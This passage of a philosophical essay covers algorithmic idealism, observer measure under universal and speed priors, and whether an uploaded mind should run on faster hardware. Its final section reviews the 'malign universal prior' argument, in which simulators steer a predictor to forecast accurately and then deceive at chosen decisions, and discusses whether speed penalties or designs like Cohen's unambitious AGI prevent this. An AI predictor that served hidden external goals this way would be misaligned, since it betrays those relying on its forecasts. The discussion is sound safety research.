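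Müller then has to explain why we seem to live in a world with stable laws. His main theorem concerns any computable probability distribution μ over an observer's experiences. The observer's chances converge to those given by μ with a probability of at least 2^(−K(μ)). Suppose a world's laws, together with instructions for finding the observer, fit into 100 bits. The observer has at least a 2^(−100) chance of ending up with experiences that follow those laws. For a world that needs 200 bits, the guaranteed chance is only 2^(−200), so simpler worlds have a higher guaranteed minimum. Müller doesn't prove that every observer's chances eventually settle into some computable pattern.

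Another theorem deals with other people. Suppose Alice sees Bob in her apparent world. The laws of that world give one set of probabilities for what Bob's brain will record next, and M, applied to Bob's own state, gives another. The two sets converge as Bob's record grows, so Alice and Bob usually share a world. But the probabilities can differ while Bob's state is much simpler than the laws of Alice's world and his location in it, and then what Alice sees happen to Bob is a poor guide to what he is likely to experience.

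Müller, like Finney, faces the problem of choosing a reference machine. Finney hoped that one machine would eventually prove to be the natural choice. Müller counts only results that hold for every universal machine as predictions of the theory. This avoids an arbitrary choice, but it leaves the theory with few definite odds. With the red and blue rooms, one machine may have a shorter code for red and another for blue, so the theory seems unable to give the watchman a specific probability for either color.

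Müller (2024), in *Algorithmic idealism*, restates the approach as two postulates that other mathematical models could also satisfy. First, an agent's state at a given moment determines everything there is to say about the agent, including its past and future. Second, the chances of the next state are those that a universal method of induction would give. He regards the version with strings of bits as preliminary, mainly because an observer whose state only gets longer can't forget anything. The revised version of another article, *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024), withdraws some earlier claims about personal identity because they don't follow from the postulates, and describes the approach as an active research program.

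### Do copies count?

Müller's test case is the Boltzmann brain, a brain that forms from random motions of matter, with false memories. Suppose the universe contains one Bob who grew up on a planet and 10^90 Boltzmann brains in exactly the same state. If Bob went by the number of copies, he should expect the chaos that a Boltzmann brain is about to experience. Müller replies that Bob is the state they all share, rather than one particular copy who doesn't know which he is, and that what he experiences next depends only on that state. M assigns a higher probability to an ordinary day on the planet, because such a day continues the patterns in Bob's memory.

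He supports this by considering how a program could follow a Boltzmann brain. A simple program could search the universe in some fixed order and output the brain states it finds, but it would have almost no chance of outputting Bob's life. A program that searched specifically for Bob's state would have to contain a full description of that state, which would make the program very long.

Müller concludes from this that the number of copies is irrelevant, whereas Finney, who uses almost the same prior, concludes that it matters. Each seems to be right about a different case. Suppose a universe has N places where a brain could be, and a fraction f of them contain Bob's state by chance. Specifying one place takes about log₂ N bits, so each of these brains gets a weight of about 1/N. There are f × N of them, so their total weight is about f. A larger universe contains more Boltzmann brains, but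 each takes more bits to locate, so their total weight stays at about f, which is extremely small.

Unlike Boltzmann brains, the copies that the machine makes of the watchman are all in one building, and a short instruction picks out each of them. So under M, making 1,024 copies instead of one can change the odds a great deal. Müller's conclusion therefore seems right for Boltzmann brains but too general.

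### Simulated agents

Müller's theory has even stranger consequences for minds that run on computers. He imagines a dying patient in 2048 who has paid a company to scan and simulate him, and who asks his doctor whether he will really wake up in the simulation. Nobody could check the answer from outside, because the simulated man would say yes whether the patient had woken up or had died and left behind a copy with his memories. Müller thinks the question still has an objective answer, which depends on the patient's state and on what is likely to follow it under M.

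Müller distinguishes two kinds of simulation. A closed simulation receives no outside input except random bits. Its world already exists as a mathematical structure, and running the program only displays it. Switching the program off therefore doesn't kill the people in it, who will almost certainly go on experiencing their world. Müller accepts that running a closed simulation in which someone suffers would be ethically unproblematic, and compares it to watching a documentary about a war.

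An open simulation receives information from our world, for instance because a programmer talks to the people inside. Predicting their experiences well then requires taking the programmer into account, so the programmer's actions can affect them, and torturing them would be a real crime. Sudden interventions are a special case. If the programmer puts a giant pink rabbit next to the house of a simulated woman called Charlie, M still assigns a higher probability to a future without the rabbit, because nothing in Charlie's memory suggests that one will appear. Charlie will probably go on living in the original world, and she was very unlikely to become the woman on the screen who sees the rabbit and remembers Charlie's life.

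Müller admits in a footnote that switching off a closed simulation makes a tiny difference, because it removes one of the programs that support the prediction. If the simulated world has its own 400-bit program, and a program that computes our world and finds the computer running the simulation takes 800 bits, the second program has only 2^(−400) of the weight of the first.

The theory's success in ordinary physics doesn't favour Müller's view over the ordinary view that a real world produces our observations, because someone who holds the ordinary view can use M only as a tool for prediction and predict the same physics. Müller hopes that this success will count in favour of the theory's predictions about cases that nobody can check, but it would be reckless to run a simulation of torture on the basis of those predictions.

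### Can computing time enter?

Under the record rule, computation time affects the agent's expectations once it replaces M with a speed prior. S_Kt divides a program's weight by the number of steps it has taken, including those used to compute the world so far. If a program has taken T steps and needs E more before the next observation, the delay multiplies its weight by T/(T + E). When T is 10^15, a delay of 10^12 steps reduces the weight by only 0.1%, but a delay of 10^18 steps reduces it by 99.9%.

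The table shows the watchman's chance of seeing red in three cases. In the last case, the world's program computes the blue room at once but needs another 10^18 steps to reach the red room.

| Case | M | S_Kt | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| One room of each colour, one bit each | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| One red room (1 bit), 1,024 blue rooms (11 bits each) | 50% | 50% | 99.9% |
| One room of each colour, red delayed by 10^18 steps | 50% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

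S differs from M in the second case even though every room takes the same time to compute. Under S, the ten extra bits for each blue room count twice, and this penalty outweighs the number of blue rooms. Someone who uses S should therefore expect to be the copy easiest to describe, even if there are a thousand others.

Finney defines measure with M, so computation time plays no part in his version of the absolute rule. If he used S_Kt instead, Dai's formula would become 2^(−(n+m))/t, where t is the number of steps that the world program and the locating program take together. Later moments would then have less measure than earlier ones, but the difference within one life would be negligible. If t grows in proportion to the age of the universe, a moment at the age of 80 has about four parts in a billion less measure than one at the age of 20.

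The penalty would matter much more in many-worlds physics, because a program that reads random bits and follows one branch does far less computation than a program that computes every branch. S_Kt would therefore assign most of our measure to worlds with a single history, even though people in those worlds have the same experiences as people in a many-worlds universe.

Müller's theory has no obvious place for time. "Now" and "next" refer only to the observer's own states, not to any outside clock. When Müller describes how a world's computation produces Bob's states, he lets the computation take any number of steps between one state and the next, as long as it eventually produces the next one.

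His second postulate requires only a universal method of induction, so one could try using a speed prior. But a speed prior can learn only worlds that are fast to compute, so it is hard to call universal. It would also conflict with the requirement that predictions hold for every universal machine, because a prediction based on computing time might hold for a classical machine and fail for a quantum one, as with Schmidhuber's prediction about quantum computers.

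### Delays that nobody notices

Bruno Marchal, another member of Dai's "everything" list, argues that computing time should not affect what anyone expects to experience. His argument uses the Universal Dovetailer, a program that runs all programs. In a message to the list, he described it as equivalent to Schmidhuber's Great Programmer. Marchal (2000) uses it in *UDA (Universal Dovetailer Argument)* to argue that if minds are computations, physics is a branch of the psychology of machines.

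The point about delays came up again when Prince (2015), in *Schmidhuber's time*, asked how such a program could ever make progress. An electron fired at a screen could land in infinitely many places, and if each one is a separate branch, the program would never finish computing a single experiment. Marchal answered that the dovetailer's steps are not moments of time, and that the people it computes can't be aware of the gigantic delays.

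Schmidhuber had made the same point about awareness in 1997, and it is surely right. Suppose a computer calculates one second of the watchman's life, does other work for a million years and then calculates the next second. His memories and all the clocks in his world are exactly as they would have been without the pause. Müller describes a related case in a speculative extension of his theory that allows forgetting. An observer's state gains a bit during an experiment, then loses it and returns to what it was. The experiment then repeats, and the observer never finds out, because future experiences depend only on the present state.

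An agent therefore can't use its experience as evidence about delays, just as no past observation could help it choose between programs A and B. But the agent still needs prior odds, and S supplies them. A defender of S can say that it weights histories by how likely they are to be computed, regardless of how they feel from inside. In the last case in the table, the watchman would feel no delay before waking in the red room. On this view, he should still expect blue, because the computation is unlikely to reach the red room.

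If Marchal's argument ruled out S just because nobody can feel a delay, it would rule out M too. M gives different weights to programs of different lengths, and nobody can feel the length of the program that computes their world.

But the argument does weaken the reason for penalising time. Marchal holds that all computations exist timelessly, as part of arithmetic, so there is no programmer who might run out of resources. Even a dovetailer that takes time will eventually reach the red room if it never stops, and a man will wake there with no sign of the delay. A watchman who thinks every computation gets done therefore has no reason to bet on blue. The bet makes sense only if he also accepts Schmidhuber's premise that long computations are less likely to happen at all.

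## Should an agent avoid running on a faster or smaller computer?

The delays in Marchal's argument occur in whatever computes the world. A mind that runs on a computer within the world also has a speed, the number of its moments the computer produces per second of the world's time. Suppose a company offers to scan the watchman's brain and run him as a program at 1,000 times his current speed. A day's thinking would take him about a minute and a half. Hal Finney concluded from the universal prior that accepting the offer would be like accepting a 99.9% chance of death, though many people would call the change an improvement.

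### Running slowly and running often

Finney at first thought it obvious that a computer's size couldn't matter to the mind running on it, and he deduced that the number of copies couldn't matter either. Dai disagreed in a January 1999 message that Finney later quoted. He argued that doubling the size of the memory elements that hold an AI's state makes that state easier to locate, which raises the AI's measure just as a second copy would. Finney came to like this proposal and extended it to speed, which he called "size in time".

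In June 2002 Finney gave a separate argument about speed. Suppose a life consists of five states, A, B, C, D and E. Three runs in a row produce ABCDE three times. A computer that divides its time between the three runs could produce AAABBBCCCDDDEEE. A single run at a third of the speed produces this same sequence, because the computer stays in each state three times as long. Finney concluded that running a mind N times slower is equivalent to running it N times. He argued the same way about space, since three computers side by side in the same state look like one computer three times as big.

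On this view, moving to a computer that runs 1,000 times faster is like having 1,000 identical copies and losing all but one. Finney admitted that his arguments weren't airtight, and in 2005 he accepted the conclusion only tentatively.

In May 2001, Finney had noticed a stranger consequence of the same reasoning. If repeated moments have more measure, we are more likely to be running on a Brownian computer than on one that only moves forwards. A Brownian computer runs on random motion, so it sometimes steps backwards and repeats what it has just done. Someone simulated on one might un-read and re-read a message half a dozen times without knowing it.

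### The cost in bits

We can calculate the loss from the length of the locating program. If the fast computer produces a tenth of a second of experience in a ten-thousandth of a second, the program needs about 72 bits to specify that time instead of 62. Under M, the ten extra bits divide the moment's weight by 1,024.

A smaller computer also takes more bits to find. A computer of one cubic centimetre has about a thousandth of the volume of a brain, so finding it takes about 288 bits instead of 278. A mind that is both 1,000 times faster and 1,000 times smaller needs 20 extra bits, so each of its moments has about a millionth as much measure as a moment in a brain.

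This agrees with the interleaving argument. The slow moment lasts as long as 1,000 fast ones, so 1,000 different programs, each using 72 bits to specify a time, can point to some part of it. Each has about a thousandth of the weight of a program that uses 62 bits, so together they have about the same weight as that one program.

The calculation is weak because it depends on a difference of only ten bits. Of Finney's 1,000 bits for the locating program, place and time account for about 340, which leaves up to 660 for recognising the mind's activity in the raw data. Memory cells, unlike neurons, form a regular grid, so the instructions for reading a computer could easily be ten bits shorter than those for reading a brain. The fast computer would then have at least as much measure per moment as the brain. The choice of reference machine could also change the comparison by far more than ten bits.

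A locating program might not use coordinates. If "the first computer to run a human mind" takes fewer bits to express than a place and a time, the shortest program will search for that computer and then read its states in order. The computer's size and speed would then hardly matter. Nobody has written any of these programs, so the factor of 1,000 is most believable for two computers of the same design, one with a slower clock, and only if coordinates are the shortest way to find them.

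### Each moment or the whole life?

If we accept the factor of 1,000, it applies to each moment. Over a year, the fast computer also produces 1,000 times as many moments. Taking the slow computer's year as the unit:

| | Number of moments | Measure of each | Total measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow computer for a year | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fast computer for a year | 1,000 | 1/1,000 | 1 |
| Fast computer for 8.8 hours | 1 | 1/1,000 | 1/1,000 |

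The fast mind has as many experiences in 8.8 hours as the slow one has in a year. Finney's comparison with death therefore fits someone who will have a fixed amount of experience. If the watchman has 40 years of experience left on either computer, he gets through them in about 15 days on the fast one, and the total measure of those experiences falls by 99.9%. But if he has 40 calendar years left, he gets 40,000 years of experience with the same total measure as before.

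Finney predicted in July 2005 that we should be surprised to find ourselves as sped-up or miniaturised minds, unless there are enough such minds to make up for their lower measure. A sped-up mind has more moments, which already make up for the lower measure of each one. If a slow mind and a fast mind both run for a year, a moment drawn at random, weighted by measure, is equally likely to come from either.

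Unlike a faster computer, a smaller one doesn't produce more moments. Copies can make up for the loss of measure, as Finney pointed out when he suggested duplicating an uploaded brain all over the world. Jonathan Colvin objected on Dai's list that shrinking observers should raise their measure, since more of them would fit into the universe. By the estimate above, though, a thousand small computers that fill the space of one brain have the same total measure as the brain.

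These figures also depend on the absolute rule, which locates every moment separately. Under the record rule, a program finds the watchman once and then follows him. When he moves to the computer, the program has to find the computer, but it can then read each new state as it appears. The higher speed adds about ten bits at most, and only once.

Even that reduction in weight may not affect what he should expect. If the scan destroys his brain, all his ordinary futures are on the fast computer, and dividing all their weights by the same number doesn't change their relative odds.

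In *UD + ASSA*, Finney (2005) recommends that someone who faces a low-measure and a high-measure future expect the high-measure one. This advice makes most sense when both futures will happen, for example because the scan leaves the brain intact. But it is unclear whether to compare single moments or totals over a period. The brain's next moment has 1,000 times the measure of the fast copy's next moment, but their totals over the next hour are equal. Under the record rule, if the brain and the copy each take one bit to pick out, the watchman has an even chance of finding himself on the computer.

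### Would a speed prior reward fast hardware?

A prior that penalises computing time might favour fast computers. Finney's calculation uses M, so we have to make our own rough estimate for a speed prior. We assume the absolute rule, a loss of ten bits per moment, and a program that computes the whole world in full detail, whether or not anyone is running a mind in it. We also assume that the number of steps needed to compute the history so far grows in proportion to the age of the universe, and that the locating program's own running time is negligible.

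A faster computer makes the watchman's thoughts occur earlier in the world's history. If a thought occurs a year earlier, simulating the world up to that point takes about 7 parts in 100 billion less computation. If a thousand years of thinking take one year instead, the reduction for the last thought is about 7 parts in 100 million. Running the chip adds no computation for the reference machine, because the program simulates the chip's atoms whether the chip is busy or idle.

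The extra bits matter far more. Under S_Kt, each fast moment loses a factor of about 1,000, as under M. Under S, with its double penalty on length, it loses a factor of 4^10, or about a million:

| Fast computer compared with slow | M | S_Kt | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| One moment, or a fixed amount of experience | 1/1,000 | 1/1,000 | 1/1,000,000 |
| The same calendar time | 1 | 1 | 1/1,000 |

The original speed prior therefore gives an agent more reason to avoid fast hardware than M does. Finney's equivalence between slowness and repetition also fails under S. If each repetition needs ten extra bits, a thousand repetitions at a thousand times the speed have, in total, only about a thousandth of the measure of one slow run. Matching the slow run would take about a million repetitions.

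The result could change if the program computes only the parts of the world that affect some observer. Suppose it has done little work so far, and most of its work from now on goes into the watchman's surroundings. For a thousand years of thought, it must compute a thousand years of surroundings if the watchman runs on a slow computer, but only one year if he runs on a fast one. By the end, the slow mind's history has taken up to 1,000 times as many steps. That would cancel the fast mind's ten-bit loss under S_Kt, but under S the fast mind would still be behind by a factor of about 1,000. Its earliest thoughts would gain almost nothing, because the two histories would have taken about the same number of steps by then.

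In such a world, heavy computing also affects everyone else, because the program may have to carry out a busy computer's calculations, whereas it can skip the atoms of an idle one. If the history so far took T steps and a new data centre adds 9T, every later moment has a tenth of the measure it would otherwise have, under either speed prior. Whether a data centre could realistically add that many steps depends on T. A supercomputer that performs 10^18 operations per second does about 3 × 10^25 in a year, which is negligible if the history has already taken 10^122 steps but would make a large difference if it had taken only 10^25.

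### Does a bigger computer contain more experience?

Many people reject the conclusion because they can't believe that a computer's size matters. Lee Corbin told Finney in 2002 that he had never thought the size of a computer affected the amount of consciousness in it, any more than bigger neurons would make experiences more intense. Finney replied that the conclusion follows if one thinks extra copies count.

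He later gave two examples to support this. In the first, a computer's memory holds two copies of a book, which are then interleaved so that every letter appears twice in a row. It is hard to say whether the memory still holds two copies or one copy in a larger format, so it would be odd if the difference mattered much.

In the second, two computers run the same program in step, and wires with adjustable resistance connect every part of one to the matching part of the other. The computers are separate when the resistance is very high and behave like one computer twice as big when it is very low. Finney found it hard to believe that turning a dial could change two people into one and back, so he concluded that the measure stays the same throughout.

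Colvin asked whether he could raise his measure by overeating or by hanging lead weights from his belt. Finney answered that only the parts that contribute to consciousness count, and accepted that measure might fall slightly as the brain shrinks in old age. Colvin still thought this approach was like judging a book's importance by its weight.

A case from 2004 is harder for Finney's view. Someone simulates a small world with coins, where heads means "live" and tails means "dead", and lays each new generation on top of the last, so that the final stack records the whole history. Finney thought that under Dai's proposal, which Dai did not necessarily endorse, the stack increases the measure of the simulated world because it makes that world easier to find. Melting the coins would remove the increase. If this is right, the watchman could make up for a faster computer by keeping bulky printouts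 of his past states.

Finney also mentioned the usual reason for denying that the stack computes anything, which is that its layers don't cause one another and nothing in it determines what would have happened if one coin had been different. Bostrom (2006) uses a similar test in *Quantity of experience* to decide how many minds a computer contains.

Bostrom argues that two brains in identical states have two experiences, not one. If they had only one, copying a brain in severe pain would do no harm. On that view, nobody could cause new pain in an infinite universe either, because every possible brain state probably exists somewhere already. Marchal called the argument about an infinite universe wishful thinking, because even if every experience occurs, some can be more common than others.

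Bostrom then imagines a computer made of copper wires and splits every wire lengthwise. The second mind appears when he inserts an insulating sheet along each wire, because the two halves can then respond differently to different inputs. Before that, a blockage in one half would have sent the current through the other. Drawing an imaginary line along the wires doesn't create a second mind, and moving the insulated halves apart doesn't add another.

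By this test, making a computer's wires twice as thick doesn't produce extra minds, and neither does slowing a mind down. The test also counts against the interleaving argument, because three consecutive stretches of state A in one slow run could not each respond to a different input, the way three separate runs could.

Bostrom accepts that the quantity of experience can be a fraction. Suppose each logic gate gives the right output only 99% of the time, but by luck an entire run contains no errors. The less reliable the gates are, the more such a run looks like a coincidence rather than a computation. Bostrom finds it implausible that experience disappears suddenly at some level of reliability, and suggests that its quantity falls gradually, so that a system might contain, say, 0.85 of a mind. Leaky insulation between two computers could also produce fractions. Bostrom can therefore let the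 number of minds rise gradually from one to two as the resistance changes, whereas Finney keeps the measure constant.

*the ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds* discusses the view that the number of physical copies of an experience can't matter because it isn't well defined. Bostrom's fractions are one way to resist this view, because a quantity can change gradually and still matter.

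Bostrom's test is easier to apply than Finney's when choosing hardware, because it depends on reliability and independence rather than bulk. It removes much of the intuitive support for the calculation under M, which came from treating a big or slow computer as several copies. It doesn't refute the calculation, because measure was never meant to be a count of minds.

### Could the watchman tell the difference?

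Stathis Papaioannou asked Finney whether people whose measure fell would get headaches or turn transparent like ghosts. Finney answered that the remaining copies would feel nothing. He compared the loss to facing an exact copy of yourself while a coin toss decides which of you dies. The survivor would have all your memories, but he thought the coin toss would still be frightening.

Papaioannou saw no reason to fear a loss of measure. On this view, each moment of experience ends anyway, and surviving just means that some later moment continues it. If one of two copies continues, both have survived. A 99.9% loss of measure therefore isn't like a 99.9% chance of death, because death means that nothing continues.

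*Double-thick transistors and other subjective phenomena* also points out that a computer with double-thick parts runs the same program as a thin one, so it behaves the same way. If you knock on the box and ask how many meals to order, both give the same answer. The exception is a computer programmed to measure its own thickness and care about it.

Neither argument is decisive against Finney, because nobody can detect a distant copy by introspection either. Bostrom makes the same reply about fractional quantities of experience. If the quantity of a pain falls from 1 unit to 0.3, the pain feels the same, but there is less of it, just as there is less pain when one person suffers than when two do.

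Reducing Suffering's *Which Computations Do I Care About?* instead proposes the moral rule that two versions of your brain deserve equal weight if you couldn't tell from the inside which one you are. By this rule, thickness never matters. Speed doesn't matter either for someone in a closed simulation, where the clocks speed up too. A fast mind that can see the outside world would notice its speed, because everything outside would seem to move 1,000 times too slowly. But it seems odd that being able to see outside should change how much the mind's experiences count.

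The question of speed also comes up in work on welfare unrelated to universal priors. Mogensen's *Welfare and felt duration* distinguishes how long an experience lasts by the clock from how long it feels, and notes that digital people might live through far more felt time than we do. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* lists as an open question which kind of duration determines the value of a pleasure or a pain.

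Finney's calculation supports weighting experiences by clock time. Under M, with coordinates, the measure of an experience is proportional to how long the hardware spends on it. An hour of felt pain on the fast computer lasts 3.6 seconds by the clock, so it has a thousandth of the measure of an hour of pain in a brain. Anyone who thinks the fast mind's pain is obviously just as bad has a reason to reject measure as a guide to value, even if M is the right prior for predicting observations.

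### Choosing the hardware

The answer depends on what limits the watchman's life. If he rents a computer for a year, the calendar is the limit. If he pays for a fixed number of calculations, the limit is the amount of experience. With the assumptions used so far, and a program that computes the whole world, the better choice is:

| What the agent goes by | Same calendar time | Same amount of experience |
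|---|---|---|
| Total measure under M or S_Kt | equal | slow, by 1,000 |
| Total measure under S | slow, by 1,000 | slow, by 1,000,000 |
| Felt time, with every moment counting equally | fast, by 1,000 | equal |

Someone who is unsure whether to go by M or by felt time doesn't have to decide between them. With a one-year lease, they can choose the fast computer, which is better by felt time and just as good under M. With a fixed number of calculations, they can choose the slow one, which is better under M and just as good by felt time. S_Kt leads to the same choices as M. But S conflicts with felt time on a one-year lease, because the slow computer is better under S.

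The agent might also care about variety. A fast year contains 1,000 times as many different moments as a slow one, each with less measure. Finney asked whether it is better to have a very pleasant experience twice, or once along with a slightly less pleasant one. Dai (2002), in *self-sampling assumption is incorrect*, answered that it depends on one's preferences, just as someone might prefer a television and a stereo to two televisions. Dai later withdrew the message's claim that this refutes the self-sampling assumption, the rule that one should reason like a randomly chosen observer.

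Finney replied that the values of experiences should add up when those who have them can't affect each other. A twentieth apple is worth less to someone who has eaten nineteen, but not to a copy in another universe. This reply doesn't apply to the watchman's fast year, because he remembers his earlier moments and can learn from them or get bored. Even if the total measure is the same, he can reasonably prefer the fast computer for what he could learn in a thousand years.

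Under the record rule, speed alone gives an agent little reason to choose either computer. The agent should compare the experiences each offers and the risk that it stops working. The same is true for an agent who accepts Papaioannou's view. Under Bostrom's test, the agent should check whether the smaller computer is less reliable, but its size doesn't otherwise matter.

Ordinary risks can outweigh the factor of 1,000 for someone who weighs outcomes by measure. Suppose each computer has a 1% chance of failing each year, and the watchman cares only about finishing a project that would take a thousand years on the slow computer and one year on the fast one. He has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of finishing on the slow computer and a 99% chance on the fast one. Under M, the moment of success has a thousandth as much measure on the fast computer as on the slow one, so multiplying chance by measure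 makes the fast computer about 23 times better. Under S, it has only a millionth as much, so the slow computer is better by a factor of about 40.

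## Does a speed penalty make it less likely that one is simulated?

The watchman, who was deciding whether to move to a computer, might already be running on one. He has a particular reason to take this seriously under M, because a program's weight doesn't depend on its running time. A short program for another, simpler world can therefore have a large weight even if intelligent life takes an enormous number of steps to appear there. If that world's inhabitants then simulate ours, the same program computes everything the watchman has seen.

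The agent can't use his past observations to rule out being simulated, because an exact simulation gives each of them a probability of 1, just as programs A and B did at the fork. But whoever runs the simulation can stop it or change what he sees next, so his future can depend on whether he is simulated.

### Christiano's argument

In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued that simulators might control much of what M predicts. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) illustrates the argument with an example in which someone uses M to predict what a person will type next. One program might simulate the person and the room, another the whole Earth, and another the whole universe from its beginning. A fourth might simulate a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours. The universe probably has a simpler starting state than the Earth or the room, but a program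 that starts there also needs instructions for finding the person. The fourth program is the shortest if the other universe has very simple laws and its inhabitants make the person easy to find.

They might have a motive to do so. If they learn their world's laws and notice that the laws are simple, they can infer that their behaviour affects the predictions of anyone, in any world, who uses M. If they care about what happens in other worlds, they can look for people who use M to make important decisions, work out what those people have observed, and copy those observations somewhere a short program would read them. That program then fits the record perfectly until the decision they care about, when they write something that serves their goals.

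Xu guesses that a universe of this kind takes between 10 and 1,000 bytes to specify. The low end comes from Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules. The simulators can also ignore every unimportant decision and every world whose version of M gives them little weight. Xu's guesses imply that this lets them give the remaining cases between 10^9 and 10^12 times as much attention, a gain of 30 to 40 bits.

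According to Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), simulators have an advantage because M doesn't include the assumption that the data belong to a thinking being. Under M, the data could come from the inside of a star, so a program for ordinary physics needs extra bits to point to a brain or a camera. Simulators are interested only in decision makers, so a program that describes their world can leave out most of those bits. Wyeth doesn't know whether this saves more bits than it takes to describe the simulators' world, and guesses that they probably don't control M in practice. Their world would have to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early, and contain a great deal of computing power and people who want to use it this way.

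Dai suggested that the simulators could run a trillion copies, which would far outweigh the original. Wyeth answered that a trillion simulations don't get a trillion times the weight of one. This seems right if it takes 40 extra bits to pick out each copy, because each then gets about a trillionth of the weight, and together they get about as much as a single simulation would, as with the 1,024 blue rooms.

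Michael Cohen, another AI safety researcher, doubts that simulators could control the output at all. In *response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, his exchange with Christiano, Cohen points out that the inhabitants of a computed world can't tell from the inside which of its features the program prints. With 80 output instructions that could each do one of three things, they face 3^80 possibilities and have no evidence to choose between them. Christiano replies that they don't need to find the right one because they can write on many simple channels at once. He adds that a program that reads an ordinary camera on Earth also needs a complicated output rule. His reply works if deliberate signals are easier to read than cameras, which is plausible, but neither of them can show it.

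### The price of a nested computation

Under a speed prior, a simulation has to pay for two worlds. The program must compute the simulators' world, including all the stars and oceans that have nothing to do with the simulation, as well as the simulation itself. We can compare this with plain physics by inventing some numbers:

| Program | Length | Steps | Weight under M | Weight under S_Kt | Weight under S |
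|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain physics | 500 bits | 2^100 | 2^(−500) | 2^(−600) | 2^(−1100) |
| Exact simulation | 470 bits | 2^150 | 2^(−470) | 2^(−620) | 2^(−1090) |

Under M, the odds are 2^30 to one, or about a billion to one, in favour of the simulation, because its program is 30 bits shorter. Under S_Kt, they are about a million to one in favour of plain physics, because the simulation is so much slower. Under S, the original speed prior, they are about a thousand to one in favour of the simulation, because the 30 bits count twice. S therefore gives the watchman higher odds of being simulated than S_Kt does whenever the simulators' program is the shorter one.

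The result under S_Kt depends on the slowdown, which is 2^50 here. A slowdown of that size would be about right if the simulators devoted one part in 10^15 of their world's activity to the simulation. If they devoted one part in a million, the slowdown would be 2^20, and S_Kt would favour the simulation by about a thousand to one. S_Kt would also favour the simulation at a slowdown of 2^50 if the simulation's program were more than 50 bits shorter than the program for plain physics. For S to favour plain physics, the slowdown would have to be above 2^60, or the simulation's program would have to be less than 25 bits shorter.

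In *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist objects to Christiano's argument on the grounds that nesting takes extra computation. Nostalgebraist points out that nobody inside a computable world can use M, because M is uncomputable. People who want predictions in a reasonable time will use something closer to a speed prior, which gives little weight to programs that compute whole universes before making a prediction. Simulators can therefore influence M, but not the priors that people use.

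One reply is that practical predictors are rarely as efficient as possible, so simulators who know a faster method than the predictor's other programs use can still outweigh those programs despite the speed penalty. By analogy, an expert can learn to influence a government's choice of advisers without building a copy of the government.

### Simulators who take shortcuts

Cohen's *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* proposed an AI that predicts its surroundings with a prior that penalises slow programs, and argued that the AI would eventually have no ambitions outside a sealed room. In the 2019 discussion of the paper, Dai and Christiano similarly objected that the most probable program might contain intelligent simulators despite the penalty.

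A program for exact physics may be short, but it runs very slowly. A good approximation is fast but needs a long program, because it contains many special rules. Simulators can combine a short program with a fast approximation, because their program only has to contain a simple world and they can work out the approximation themselves. Dai added that the program might contain a single artificial reasoner, running directly on the reference machine, instead of a whole civilisation.

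Suppose the simulators' world takes 2^80 steps to produce them and run their approximation, and their program has 480 bits. Writing the approximation out directly takes 600 bits, but it runs in 2^60 steps. The last column divides by the seventh power of the running time:

| Program | Length | Steps | Weight under S_Kt | Weight with a steeper penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain physics | 500 bits | 2^100 | 2^(−600) | 2^(−1200) |
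| Simulators with an approximation | 480 bits | 2^80 | 2^(−560) | 2^(−1040) |
| The approximation alone | 600 bits | 2^60 | 2^(−660) | 2^(−1020) |

Under S_Kt the simulators now outweigh plain physics by about a trillion to one. No penalty on running time can reverse this, because their program is shorter and faster. Only the directly written approximation can outweigh them, and only if the penalty is steeper than the sixth power of the running time. Christiano accepted that a steep enough penalty might work, but thought the only good arguments for this applied when program length hardly mattered.

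The drawback of a speed penalty is that an agent using it gives almost no weight to exact physics and expects the world to follow an approximation that is faster to compute. The approximation makes little difference to predictions about the watchman's pump, but it might well leave out large quantum computations.

Cohen answered that a method runs more slowly inside a simulated world than directly on the reference machine, and was 97% confident that the slowdown is at least a factor of two. Christiano replied that a program could give its simulators direct access to the machine, which would avoid the slowdown. He and Dai agreed that this is possible only on some universal machines, so the choice of reference machine matters here too.

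Cohen also argued that a program that predicts well and later deceives must be longer than one that only predicts well. Xu rejects this because the deception follows from the simulators' goals and doesn't have to be written into the program. The simulators predict well at first because that helps them achieve those goals.

Cohen's best answer was that a short program could search for the fast approximation without any simulators. Christiano objected that trying every possibility would take far too long, and that an efficient search would probably need an intelligent reasoner. Cohen thought a powerful search method might itself be short, as many useful algorithms are. Whether a moderate speed penalty is enough depends on who is right, which nobody has settled.

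Cohen eventually put the chance that simulators would dominate the original prior at about one in five, called that very high for practical purposes, and conceded the point. That estimate was for a design that uses only the most probable program. The risk is greater in a mixture such as M or S_Kt, where simulators can have influence even if their program is not the most probable. The version of the proposal published in 2020 uses a completely different prior, and its argument depends on an assumption about how much memory different programs need.

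### Copies that cost nothing extra

A speed penalty works even less well against simulators who use real planets instead of computers. Jessica Taylor, in *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* (2017), imagines aliens who build "zoos", copies of the Earth in other parts of the universe, and use hidden nanobots to change what happens there. Dai's trillion copies were of this kind.

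If the world's program computes every atom anyway, a zoo adds no steps, but it comes later in history than the original Earth. If the number of steps grows in proportion to the universe's age, either speed prior penalizes a zoo built when the universe is a thousand times older by a factor of about 1,000, or ten bits. Under S_Kt, simulators could make up for that penalty by shortening the description needed to find the observer by more than ten bits.

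Taylor gives another reason to doubt that a speed prior would solve the problem. A program doesn't have to simulate the aliens to predict what they would do. It could start from the laws of physics and reason about how likely the Earth is to be in a zoo, and a program that does this might be both short and fast. A commenter asked how the program could know what the aliens would show us without simulating them. Rough reasoning might be enough to predict that something will change, but predicting the exact change seems much harder.

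In a review published below Xu's article, Vanessa Kosoy argues that the problem can affect any powerful predictor that prefers simple explanations, tries to explain its own observations, and can reason about which worlds produce simulators. Speed priors have the first two features, so on this view they help only if they prevent that kind of reasoning.

In the 2025 discussion of Wyeth's article, one participant defended strict limits on both program length and running time, pointing out that the usual bound on total error still holds relative to any program within those limits. A critic replied that the limits would usually exclude our own universe, which is very slow to compute, and that the winning program might be another predictor with its own goals. Such a predictor could predict well for years and then make one deliberate mistake without violating the bound.

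### What should the watchman do differently?

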